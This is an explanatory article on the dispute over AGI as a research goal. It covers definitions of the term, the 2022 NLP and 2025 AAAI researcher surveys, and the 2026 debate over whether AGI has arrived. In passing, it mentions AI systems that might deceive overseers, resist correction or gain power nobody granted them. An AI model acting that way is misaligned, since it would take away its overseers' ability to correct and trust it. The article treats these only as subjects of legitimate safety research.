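# AGI hype and the dispute over artificial general intelligence as a research priority

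## What "AGI", "hype" and "priority" mean in this dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad, roughly human-level ability across many kinds of task, unlike a system built only to play chess or filter spam. Researchers have not agreed on a more precise definition. Some of the largest AI companies nonetheless name AGI as their goal, and part of the research community studies the dangers it might bring. Other researchers object that the term is vague, serves the companies that use it, and draws attention away from the documented harms of deployed AI systems, such as wrongful arrests and fraud. The dispute is hard for outsiders to follow because critics who sound alike often object to different things, and their opponents often have different systems in mind.

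### How the term spread

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently coined the term for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote.

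Goertzel's circle rallied around the phrase. Mainstream AI had retreated to narrow problems during the slump of the 1990s. Anyone who talked about building thinking machines risked being thought "a nutcase", Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026). The community's early definitions centred on learning. Goertzel's book described systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can learn to solve problems they had no knowledge of when they were built. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes another early definition, by Peter Voss, which calls for a system that acquires a very wide range of skills on its own and improves its own cognitive ability through self-directed learning.

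AGI became a corporate goal in 2018, when OpenAI published a charter that made it the company's mission. The company has since changed its wording. Its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to AI systems "generally smarter than humans", which is a different test from the charter's. In April 2026 its chief executive, Altman, restated the mission in *Our principles* without defining AGI, and used both "superintelligence" and "truly general AI" there. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interpreted the new text as a shift in emphasis from AGI to the question of who holds power over AI.

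Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that later writers weakened it to mean high benchmark scores or economically useful work. This is a fair account of the usage that came from Legg and Goertzel, but it fits the first use of the term less well, since Gubrud was already thinking of usefulness in industry and war.

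Many people now also say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complained to Musser. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Musser explains that a system's breadth is separate from its level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

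### Four definitions

The oldest of the four is, strictly, a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply to a person, a dog, a fly or a chatbot. An IQ score would not do, because it only places someone within a population, and the population of machines changes with every technical advance. They looked for an absolute scale instead, and defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Goals enter as rewards, for the same reason that an experimenter feeds a rat: the tester cannot assume that the subject understands instructions. The formal version is

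Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

where π is the agent and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and that pays out a bounded total of reward. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ, so simple environments weigh more; one whose shortest program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. The scale reaches from the simplest reactive agents up to a theoretical optimum. Nobody can apply it directly to real systems, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, raises a deeper objection: program length depends on the choice of reference computer, and a suitable choice can make any software agent come out as optimal.

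OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition is attractive because it uses economic value as a measure and does not depend on how a system works internally. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", identifies two problems with the definition. Some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price. A system also produces economic value only once somebody deploys it, and legal or ethical concerns may prevent deployment even when the system could do the job.

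Their own proposal replaces the single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance, in five levels above "No AI": Emerging (about the level of an unskilled person), Competent (at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill), Expert (90th), Exceptional (99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). The other axis is generality, which is either narrow or general. A chess engine rates high on performance but is narrow. They rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as "Emerging AGI", the lowest of the five general levels, and judged that their Competent level best matched what most earlier writers had meant by AGI. To count as general, a system doesn't need physical skills, but it must be able to learn new skills. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel later objected that generality also comes in degrees, and proposed five levels of it, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

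In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) drew on the tests that psychologists use on people. They define AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They divide these into ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and only a system that scores 100% qualifies as AGI. In their 2025 scoring, GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 reached 57%, both with zero for long-term memory storage. A full score is a stricter standard than "well-educated adult" suggests, because it requires mastery of all ten areas, which few graduates have.

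### One system, four verdicts

Suppose a company sells a system that drafts contracts, reconciles accounts, builds spreadsheets and answers correspondence better than nine in ten professionals. It works through the day unattended but retains nothing it is taught, so a clerk who explains a client's filing rules on Monday has to explain them again on Tuesday.

| Definition | Is the office system AGI? | What decides the matter |
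|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | No verdict | The measure gives a position on a scale and no threshold |
| OpenAI | Possibly | How much valuable work is office work, and whether physical work counts |
| Morris and colleagues | Probably not, on a strict reading | Whether learning that vanishes overnight is learning a new skill |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Zero for long-term memory storage caps the score at 90% |

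Even without a threshold, the Legg and Hutter measure would lower the system's score, because the system would earn little reward in any environment where reward comes only after long experience. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, a shorter presentation of the same idea, treats learning and adapting as central to intelligence.

The charter's definition doesn't require a system to learn. A forgetful system would qualify if most economically valuable work is done at a desk and the system outperforms people at it. Morris and colleagues thought OpenAI probably did not mean to include physical work, since it had closed its robotics division in 2021. It is less clear whether such a forgetful system could outperform people at most office work. One of the sample memory tests that Hendrycks and colleagues give is to format a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week,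 which a new employee can do. Forgetfulness may therefore still count against a system under the charter's definition, by hurting its performance.

"Levels of AGI" is unclear about how durable a system's learning must be. Read strictly, it puts the office system in the narrow column, as a very good specialist. Yet in 2023 it put ChatGPT in the general column, although ChatGPT had no lasting memory of its lessons either. The paper evidently accepts some learning within a conversation as enough for the lowest level, and it does not specify how durable learning must be for the higher ones.

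An engineer might patch the system by having it write notes each evening and reread them each morning. Hendrycks and colleagues call such arrangements "capability contortions" and regard them as hiding a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues, whose 2026 framework also lists learning and memory among ten faculties, would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and judge it only by what it accomplishes. The same system could therefore fail one test and pass the other, though both tests draw on the study of human cognition.

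Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a similar exercise on the simplified claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on psychological profiles or on efficiency in acquiring skills, and the economic definition could not be applied without evidence that the systems had replaced labour. He chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the result is more an illustration of the problem than a measurement of it. Like the office example, it shows that two people can accept every fact about a system and still disagree over whether it is AGI, which is one reason announcements that AGI has arrived do little to settle the dispute.

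### Hype, error and optimism

People in the field often use the word "hype" but seldom define it. Bennett complains that hype and speculation have turned AGI into a Rorschach test, in which each viewer sees something different, but does not explain what hype is. A workable definition is that hype is a claim about a technology that both goes beyond the evidence and attracts money, attention or authority.

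Error differs from hype on both counts. A researcher who misjudges a result in her notebook has made an error, but nobody has gained by it. A claim is also an error only if it is false, while whether it is hype depends on how well it was supported when someone made it, so even a careful prediction can be an error, and a hyped one can come true by luck. OpenAI's worry about releasing GPT-2, its 2019 language model, is a borderline case. Altman recalls that the company was nervous and now calls the worry misplaced, so by his own account it was an error. Whether it was also hype depends on how good the reasons for worry were at the time, and on whether the public warning brought the company attention it would not otherwise have had.

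Optimism is an attitude towards outcomes, and it does not have to go beyond the evidence. Altman states a hope when he writes of flourishing on a scale that is hard to imagine and adds that nothing guarantees it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in 2026 when he put himself at "70 to 80% there" on the way to AGI. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* presented his remark alongside objections from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Brockman gave no scale that others could use to check the figure, and OpenAI raises money on the prospect of AGI. His remark is therefore a fair candidate for hype even if he believes it, because the definition does not require dishonesty.

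A warning of catastrophe also counts as hype if it goes beyond the evidence and wins its author funding or influence. This matters because critics of AGI hype target people who predict catastrophe as often as people who sell the technology.

### Four separate claims

Morris and colleagues observe that the concept of AGI matters to people as a goal, as a prediction and as a marker of where extreme risks begin. A complaint about AGI hype may be aimed at any of these or at the term itself.

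1. The term is too vague to use.
2. Forecasts of AGI's arrival are inflated.
3. AGI is a bad goal for research.
4. AGI is a bad object of concern.

Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. Marcus, for example, makes the second claim but evidently rejects the first. He has attacked predictions of imminent AGI for years, and told a Royal Society audience in 2025 that society was placing a trillion-dollar bet on them. But he also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which suggests he thinks the term can be made precise. In its strongest form, the first claim even undermines the second. If "AGI" meant nothing, a forecast of AGI for 2028 would have no content, so it could not be too early.

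The vagueness of the term "AGI" also does little to settle whether AGI is a good goal. A precisely defined machine might still be foolish to build, and a vague aim can guide useful work, as it has in biology, where researchers have no agreed definition of life. Timing also affects the third claim, in an unexpected way. If AGI is a bad goal, a short timeline makes the objection more pressing.

A critic of AGI need not care much about definitions. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay that appeared soon after OpenAI released its o3 model, calls the multitude of definitions "a symptom, not the disease". It argues that the deeper problem is that people value AGI for its presumed effects on the world but have to define it by properties of the system, which are only weakly linked to those effects. The effects depend on how businesses and institutions adopt a system, which happens slowly. Capability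 is also distinct from power, since people decide what a capable system may control. The essay concludes that there is no point at which AI suddenly escapes human control, and that a company's announcement of AGI would have no consequences for safety. This supports a version of the fourth claim, but leaves room for worry about particular systems and what people allow them to do. The argument would fail if capable systems could gain power that nobody had granted them.

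Even if the first claim were entirely right, most of the fourth would remain open. Researchers can study whether an AI system deceives its overseers or resists correction without deciding whether to call it AGI. Aguilera Briones thinks the definition should come first wherever a contract or regulation depends on the word, but makes an exception for this kind of safety research.

### AGI as a goal and AGI as a concern

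The third and fourth claims correspond to two attitudes that people often merge under the word "priority". Treating AGI as a goal means thinking that AI research should aim to build it. Treating AGI as a concern means thinking that researchers should study its possible arrival, benefits and risks, whether or not they want anyone to build it.

Many people treat both building AGI and making it safe as priorities. In its charter, OpenAI commits to try to build AGI directly, and a few lines later worries that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promises to stop competing with a rival that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first, and to help that rival instead.

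Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, rejects AGI as a goal but shares the concern about its dangers. He has spent most of his career on how to keep a machine more intelligent than people from destroying them. In a March 2023 essay for Time magazine, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs because he expected that building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions would kill everyone. He would welcome the conclusion that AGI is a poor research goal, so arguing for it does not challenge his position. A critic of his position has to dispute the fourth claim by showing that the danger is unreal, or too remote or ill-defined to study usefully.

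Priority adds a comparison to either attitude. Giving a subject priority means giving it scarce resources, such as money, computing power, researchers' time and regulators' attention, ahead of other subjects. A person may think the risks of AGI deserve some study but rank them below documented harms. Another may rank existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) above everything else and still think documented harms are serious. Statements of principle often omit this ranking. Altman, for example, commits OpenAI both to preventing catastrophic harm and to minimising "local harms", but does not say which comes first when there are too few people to work on both.

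## What researchers say about AGI as a goal and as a concern

Two surveys asked researchers directly about AGI and priorities, and their results seem to conflict because the questions were different. A 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, asked about AGI as a concern, and 58% thought it should be a significant priority for their field. A survey in a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional association of AI researchers, asked about AGI as a goal, and 77% of respondents put something else ahead of it.

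### The NLP Community Metasurvey, 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reported the views of 327 researchers who had each co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The language models GPT-3 and PaLM had revived talk of AGI by then. Because of their age, the results are a poor guide to opinion today.

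Respondents marked each statement "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". The organisers left out a neutral option because they wanted people to work out which side they were on. Respondents then predicted what share of the target group would agree with each statement, which is why the project is called a metasurvey. The organisers took this idea from a survey of philosophers. The makers of that survey suspected that a field's received wisdom rests on what people think other people think.

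The first statement about AGI was that "understanding the potential development" of AGI and its benefits and risks "should be a significant priority for NLP researchers". The second was that recent work on large-scale models, such as language models, represents "significant steps toward the development of AGI". In a shorter conference version with the same title, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) compared predicted agreement with actual agreement. The table shows their results for the four statements on AGI and major risks and for one on scaling (training similar models with more data and computing power).

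| Statement, shortened | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| Recent large-scale modelling is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
| Decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
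| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |

The first statement does not imply that anyone should build AGI. A researcher who dreads AGI and one who is trying to build it could both agree that the field should understand it.

Respondents also did not have to rank AGI against other goals. They could call it a significant priority without giving up anything else, and many supported other priorities too. In the same survey, 60% said that the carbon footprint of training large models should be a major concern, and 82% wanted greater priority for insights from neighbouring sciences such as cognitive science. The 58% is good evidence that most respondents thought AGI worth serious study, but much weaker evidence that they would have moved money or staff to it from other work.

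Respondents who thought AGI should be a priority were more likely to see recent work as a significant step towards it (74%, compared with 37% of those who did not). On these figures, roughly 15% of respondents wanted AGI to be a priority but did not think recent work had brought it significantly closer. About as many saw a significant step but did not want AGI to be a priority.

Michael and colleagues also looked for answers that tended to go together. One group, which they labelled "Concern about Fast Progress", linked both AGI answers to the views that it is unethical to release systems that people can easily misuse, that carbon footprint is a major concern, and that automation by AI could plausibly transform society this century. Concern about AGI therefore tended to accompany concern about present-day harms, which doesn't fit the picture of two hostile camps. The tendency was mild at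 most, since the pattern accounted for only 5.5% of the variation in the answers.

Another 23% of respondents agreed that AI could plausibly bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution but disagreed that AGI should be a priority. They made up more than half of the people who rejected AGI as a priority. They may have expected ordinary automation to transform the economy without anything that deserves the name AGI, or they may have disliked the term. Michael and colleagues concluded that AI's large-scale effects can be discussed separately from the debate about AGI.

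### What respondents meant by AGI

The organisers did not define AGI because they expected some respondents to object to any definition. Instead, they told respondents to use the meaning they thought the community should adopt. The 58% therefore combines answers to different questions. One respondent may have had in mind a machine that does most paid work, and another a machine that learns as flexibly as a person.

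Respondents could also say that the question was ill-posed, that they knew too little, or that they preferred not to answer. The percentages exclude anyone who chose these options, as committed critics of the term "AGI" might well have done. Michael and colleagues report that fewer than 20% of respondents declined to take a side on any question, and fewer than 10% on three-quarters of the questions. If nearly 20% did so on the AGI question, the 58% would fall to about 46% of all respondents, so the narrow majority among those who took a side may not have been a majority overall.

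### What respondents thought their colleagues believed

The predictions for both AGI statements were within two percentage points of the actual results. Michael and colleagues inferred that the community knew AGI was controversial and advised researchers not to take either side for granted when writing for a broad NLP audience.

Some of this accuracy may be luck. Respondents who do not know what their colleagues think will probably guess near the middle, and the organisers acknowledge that such guesses pull the average prediction towards 50%. The prediction will then seem accurate on any question where opinion is split roughly evenly. The catastrophe statement is better evidence that researchers knew their colleagues' views, since the average guess was 37% and the true figure was 36%.

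The survey's largest gap between predicted and actual views was on scaling. Respondents thought that almost half of their colleagues believed scaling would be enough, when only about one in six did. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of scaling did not represent the field. Part of the gap probably arose because unsure respondents guessed near the middle, but that hardly changes how few researchers held a view so prominent in public.

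### The statement about catastrophe

The statement about a catastrophe on the level of nuclear war drew a lot of criticism. Some respondents thought the comparison was far too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder version. Michael and colleagues therefore think 36% understates how many respondents were seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. Others objected to the phrase about decisions made by AI, because people choose the training data, design and uses of every system.

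The word "plausible" also sets no level of probability, so people who put the chance at 1% and at 50% could both agree with the statement. The statement doesn't mention AGI, extinction or loss of human control, so a faulty automated system in a weapons network would satisfy it. Surveys that ask researchers for the probability of human extinction are a better guide to opinion about existential risk.

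Agreement was 46% among women and 53% among people who considered themselves an underrepresented minority in NLP. Michael and colleagues suggest that the record of disproportionate harm to these groups may have made them more pessimistic about future technology. If so, some people worry about catastrophe because of documented harms, and do not see the two concerns as competing. Even among those who expected NLP to do good on balance in future, 32% thought such a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of those who did not expect this.

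### Who answered the NLP survey

Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met the publication requirement. The organisers counted 6,323 eligible people, so about 5% of them took part. At most about 190 people, or 3% of those eligible, agreed that AGI should be a significant priority. Even a random sample of 327 would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

The survey's respondents were not a random sample. The organisers advertised on Twitter, on mailing lists and at a conference in Dublin, and sent personal invitations to senior researchers. More respondents heard of the survey through Twitter (37%) than in any other way. About 58% of respondents came from the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's professional body. The Asia-Pacific region was underrepresented, with 8% of respondents and 26% of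 members.

This imbalance may have raised agreement with both AGI statements, although the evidence is indirect. In the United States, 61% of respondents thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some sense, compared with 31% in Europe. People who held that view were also more likely to see recent work as a step towards AGI.

Respondents' choices of charity are weak evidence that the sample included sympathisers with both sides of the dispute, since people choose charities for many reasons. The organisers gave $10 per respondent to a charity the respondent chose. About 165 people picked a fund run by GiveWell, a charity evaluator popular with effective altruists, many of whom worry about existential risk from AI. Another 114 picked the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known critics of the pursuit of AGI, had founded the year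 before.

Michael and colleagues caution that they see the responses as somewhere between sincere belief and signalling. With a term as charged as "AGI", someone may agree with a statement because it seems to belong to their side, or because they think the field undervalues the point.

### The AAAI survey, 2025

*Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025) combines a study led by experienced researchers with a survey of AAAI's wider community. Francesca Rossi, the association's president at the time, chose 24 researchers to lead the study, and outside contributors helped. It ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and covered 17 topics, including AGI. The survey received 475 responses. About 67% of respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. Roughly a fifth were students, and just over half of respondents were in North America. Each chapter gives the views of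 the researchers who wrote it and then summarises the survey answers on its topic.

Panel members returned to AGI in December 2025 in the first of a series of recorded discussions, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

Teun van der Weij summarised the main survey answers on AGI in a post on the forum LessWrong. Asked to choose between two priorities, 77% of respondents chose designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% chose the direct pursuit of AGI. Most respondents (76%) thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI, but 70% opposed a halt to AGI research.

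The 77% is a clear result, but the first option was hard to refuse, because hardly anyone favours AI systems with an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits. Choosing it is also compatible with wanting AGI. A researcher might hope to reach AGI eventually by building systems whose risks are acceptable at each stage. Most respondents did not want to put AGI first, but this does not mean that most thought it a bad goal, and the opposition to a halt suggests that many did not.

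People chose whether to take part in this survey and then which topics to answer questions about, so the respondents on each topic were self-selected twice. Just over 55% of respondents answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body, such as robots. If the share who answered the AGI questions was within that range, it amounted to between about 150 and 260 people, and the 77% represents between about 110 and 200 people. The direction of the bias is hard to guess because the topic would have attracted both people who work towards AGI and people who are tired of hearing about it.

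In the NLP survey, by contrast, all participants received the same statements, so interest in AGI could have affected who took part but not who saw the AGI questions.

### Perception and reality

The AAAI report has a separate chapter on hype, *AI Perception vs. Reality* (2025), chaired by the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks. It describes repeated cycles of excessive hype since the 1950s, some of which ended in "AI winters", when funding dried up. The chapter also gives an example of hype misleading researchers outside AI. Social scientists studied how to find new work for truck drivers displaced by self-driving trucks, but the trucks did not arrive when forecast.

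Only 36% of the survey's respondents, or about 171 people, answered the questions for this chapter. Of these, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches the reality of research and development. When asked how the mismatch was hindering AI research, 74% said that hype drives the directions of research, 12% said that theoretical research was suffering, and 4% said that fewer students were interested in academic research.

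The chapter warns that these respondents were self-selected. People who are annoyed by hype have an obvious reason to choose questions about it. The 79% amounts to about 135 of the 475 people who took the survey. If all the others had answered, the overall figure could have ranged from 28%, if they all thought that perception matched reality, to 92%, if none of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range shows how little the answers establish about the full group.

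The questions also have problems. The perception question did not ask whether people overestimate or underestimate AI, so respondents who believed either would have disagreed. The chapter interprets the result to mean that respondents think AI is overrated, which fits the 74% who blamed hype. But the question behind that 74% assumed that a mismatch existed and was doing harm.

These questions did not mention AGI either. They asked about "AI", a term the chapter criticizes as too broad. It cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil*, which compares talking about "AI" to having only the word "vehicle" for bicycles, rockets and nuclear submarines. A researcher might think the public overestimates chatbots but underestimates the software that checks computer chips for errors.

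Despite these faults, the answers are useful testimony, because the respondents were in a position to see how hype affects their field. More than 120 AI researchers said that it was shaping what the field works on. Of those who answered, 78% supported a community effort to check claims about AI, and 87% supported one to educate the public, including journalists and investors.

### How summaries have misreported the surveys

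Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed that view to "a panel of hundreds of artificial intelligence researchers". The panel had 24 members, as the article later says, and the hundreds were survey respondents. The respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. This is a narrower claim than the headline's, since someone could hold it and still think those approaches are a useful part of the way there.

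Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* gave the 76% as a share of all 475 researchers surveyed, but it almost certainly describes a smaller group because respondents chose their topics. The 79% and the 74% on perception and hype also describe a smaller group, of about 171 people. Combining these figures with the 76% into a single verdict on AGI would also be a mistake, because they come from different questions and partly from different people.

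The title of one online summary also oversimplifies the NLP survey. It reads "Survey of NLP Researchers: NLP is contributing to AGI progress; major catastrophe plausible", but 43% of those who took a side rejected the first claim and 64% rejected the second.

### Why 58% and 77% are compatible

Suppose the same 100 people had answered both surveys, with 58 saying that understanding AGI should be a significant priority and 77 putting an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. At least 35 of them would have given both answers, since 58 and 77 add up to 135. Those answers would be compatible, because someone can want researchers to study what AGI might do without wanting them to pursue it directly.

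Other combinations make sense too. An engineer at a company trying to build AGI might want researchers to understand it and also want to pursue it directly. A critic who thinks AGI is a fantasy would probably disagree that understanding it should be a priority, and would also prefer to design systems with acceptable risks. Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide halt to large training runs, could agree with the majority on both questions but would then disagree with the 70% who opposed a halt.

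It would therefore be wrong to cite the 58% as support for building AGI, or the 77% as evidence that researchers think AGI is not worth worrying about. The difference between the figures is not a trend either, because NLP authors answered one question in 2022 and a broader group of AI researchers answered a different one two or three years later.

The figures on progress are compatible for a similar reason. In 2022, 57% of the NLP respondents thought that recent large-scale modelling was a significant step towards AGI, and in the AAAI survey 76% doubted that scaling current approaches would get there. A method can be a significant step towards AGI without being enough to reach it. Many of the NLP respondents must have thought something like this, because only 17% of them thought that scaling existing techniques could solve every important problem in their own field.

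### How the answers on scaling have aged

The answers on scaling are more dated than the rest, because both questions were about the technology of their day. "Established existing techniques" in mid-2022 meant the methods behind models such as GPT-3 and PaLM. By the time of the AAAI survey, researchers were also training models on feedback from thousands of people, connecting them to search tools and developing so-called large reasoning models. The two groups were therefore judging different methods. They were also judging them against different targets, since the 2022 question was about problems in NLP and did not mention AGI. The difference between 83% in 2022 and 76% in the AAAI survey therefore does not show that scepticism about scaling fell.

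It is also unclear whether later progress has proved the sceptics wrong. Michael and colleagues raised this difficulty in 2023, noting that other researchers had called GPT-4 a step towards AGI and that more training data had continued to improve performance. But the best models also relied on new techniques, such as Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model's behaviour using a list of written principles. A sceptic from 2022 can say that scaling existing techniques was not enough, since companies had to add new ones. A believer in scaling can answer that the additions were refinements and would have achieved little on small models. The survey did not specify how new a technique had to be to count against scaling, so it cannot settle the matter.

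Some of the beliefs behind the scepticism are more specific. In 2022, half of the NLP respondents thought that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as diagrams of syntax. In the AAAI survey, 62% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. The AAAI report acknowledges that large models developed surprising informal reasoning abilities through training on huge amounts of text, but adds that this reasoning is not guaranteed to be correct, whereas symbolic methods can provide such a guarantee. The success of language models has therefore weakened the case that systems need symbolic methods to reason at all, but has done little to weaken the case for using them where errors would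 have serious consequences.

The AGI scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, which rose from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5, also lend some support to each side. GPT-4 came out the year after the NLP survey and GPT-5 a few months after the AAAI report, so neither group of respondents had seen the model that followed. So large an increase in little more than two years would probably have surprised many of the sceptics. Yet both models lack long-term memory, which is the sort of gap that a sceptic about scaling would have predicted. Newer models have since replaced both, and the 17% and the 76% are now best treated as opinions about earlier generations of AI.

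## Can anyone tell whether AGI has been reached?

Both surveys treated AGI as a future development. In 2026, four academics writing in the journal Nature and the head of the chip company Nvidia claimed that it had already arrived, and the president of OpenAI made the same claim more tentatively. These claims provide a practical test of the complaint that the term is vague. If "AGI" has a usable meaning, people who study the same system should be able to agree on whether it is AGI, or at least on what evidence would settle the question.

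### The case made in Nature

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argued that it does. The four work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. Erika Johnson, in an article for the University of California San Diego, and the philosophy news site Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, describe the argument, which has four main premises:

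1. People have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence is a matter of enough breadth (ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and enough depth (strong performance within them). It doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, which no person has, and it doesn't have to work the way a human brain works.
3. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines by the same standard.
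4. By that standard, current language models have enough breadth and depth.

The evidence for the fourth premise comes in tiers. The lowest is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and decides whether it is a person. Another group at the university found in March 2025 that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a person 73% of the time, more often than they correctly identified the real people. The next tier is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. Chen and colleagues think that models have reached both tiers. They don't require the third, revolutionary scientific discovery, because few people reach it either.

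The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so critics have to reject at least one of them. Several criticised the second for what it leaves out. Chen and colleagues say that a system can be intelligent without a body or goals of its own, and compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. They dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. In the comments on Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that the article's own definition of general intelligence, a common one, is also centred on humans, because it requires the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

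They make a similar argument about learning. A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one, they say, so a model that learns from vast amounts of data is not less intelligent for it. This is a reasonable defence of slow learners, but it is less persuasive for a system that stops learning once its training ends, like the office system that needs the same instructions every morning.

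A blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), complains that the article by Chen and colleagues slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters because someone who hears that AGI is here may expect a machine that can take over most paid work. Chen and colleagues do not claim that such a machine exists, and they criticise industry leaders for basing standards on profitability.

### Benchmarks, behaviour and the fake fruit problem

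Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that success on tests does not amount to generality. A benchmark isolates a narrow skill under controlled conditions, and developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks themselves or on data that closely resemble them. Earlier chatbots passed versions of the Turing test by exploiting the gullibility of non-expert judges. They also cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after small changes to the questions, which suggests that the models were relying on something other than the medical content.

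These are good reasons to discount many high scores, but they don't settle whether models have the ability. Even *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which argues that no machine will ever achieve AGI, concedes that compromised benchmarks weaken the case for general intelligence but do not prove it impossible. It also acknowledges that models still achieve measurable, if more modest, results on tests designed to resist contamination.

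The reply's economic evidence is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate that automation by AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. But economic effects also depend on how quickly firms reorganise their work around a new tool, so a generally intelligent system that hardly anyone used would produce the same figures.

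They also dispute the third premise, that behaviour is the right thing to judge by. Psychologists once trained pigeons to tell photographs with people from those without, and the birds could then sort new pictures, but few would conclude that they reasoned abstractly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also compare how people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models stayed confident even when the uncertainty was flagged in the material they received.

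This comparison is the best evidence in the reply, but it doesn't quite support the point. Confidence is a form of behaviour, so the researchers found the difference by observing behaviour. The result therefore shows that a crude behavioural test can miss what a more thorough one detects. Chen and colleagues could accept that and keep their third premise.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a more fundamental objection in the Daily Nous comments. A look-up table large enough to hold a suitable reply to anything a person might type would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent, so the right behaviour does not guarantee intelligence. Chen and colleagues can reply that they treat behaviour only as evidence, as we do with people. Maudlin answers that evidence has to be weighed along with everything else we know. A shopper can usually trust a glance to identify real fruit, but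 not after learning that skilled workers have filled the shop with imitations. He thinks an engineered system's fluent answers are likewise weaker evidence of intelligence than a person's.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that it is circular to optimise a language model to produce text that resembles the work of a thinking person and then treat the resemblance as evidence of thought. This is a serious objection to the Turing test, which a system passes by persuading a judge, but it has less force where the judge's impression doesn't matter. Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or doesn't, and a correct solution to a new mathematical problem is correct however the system produced it. His argument therefore weakens the lowest tier of the evidence much more than the tier above it.

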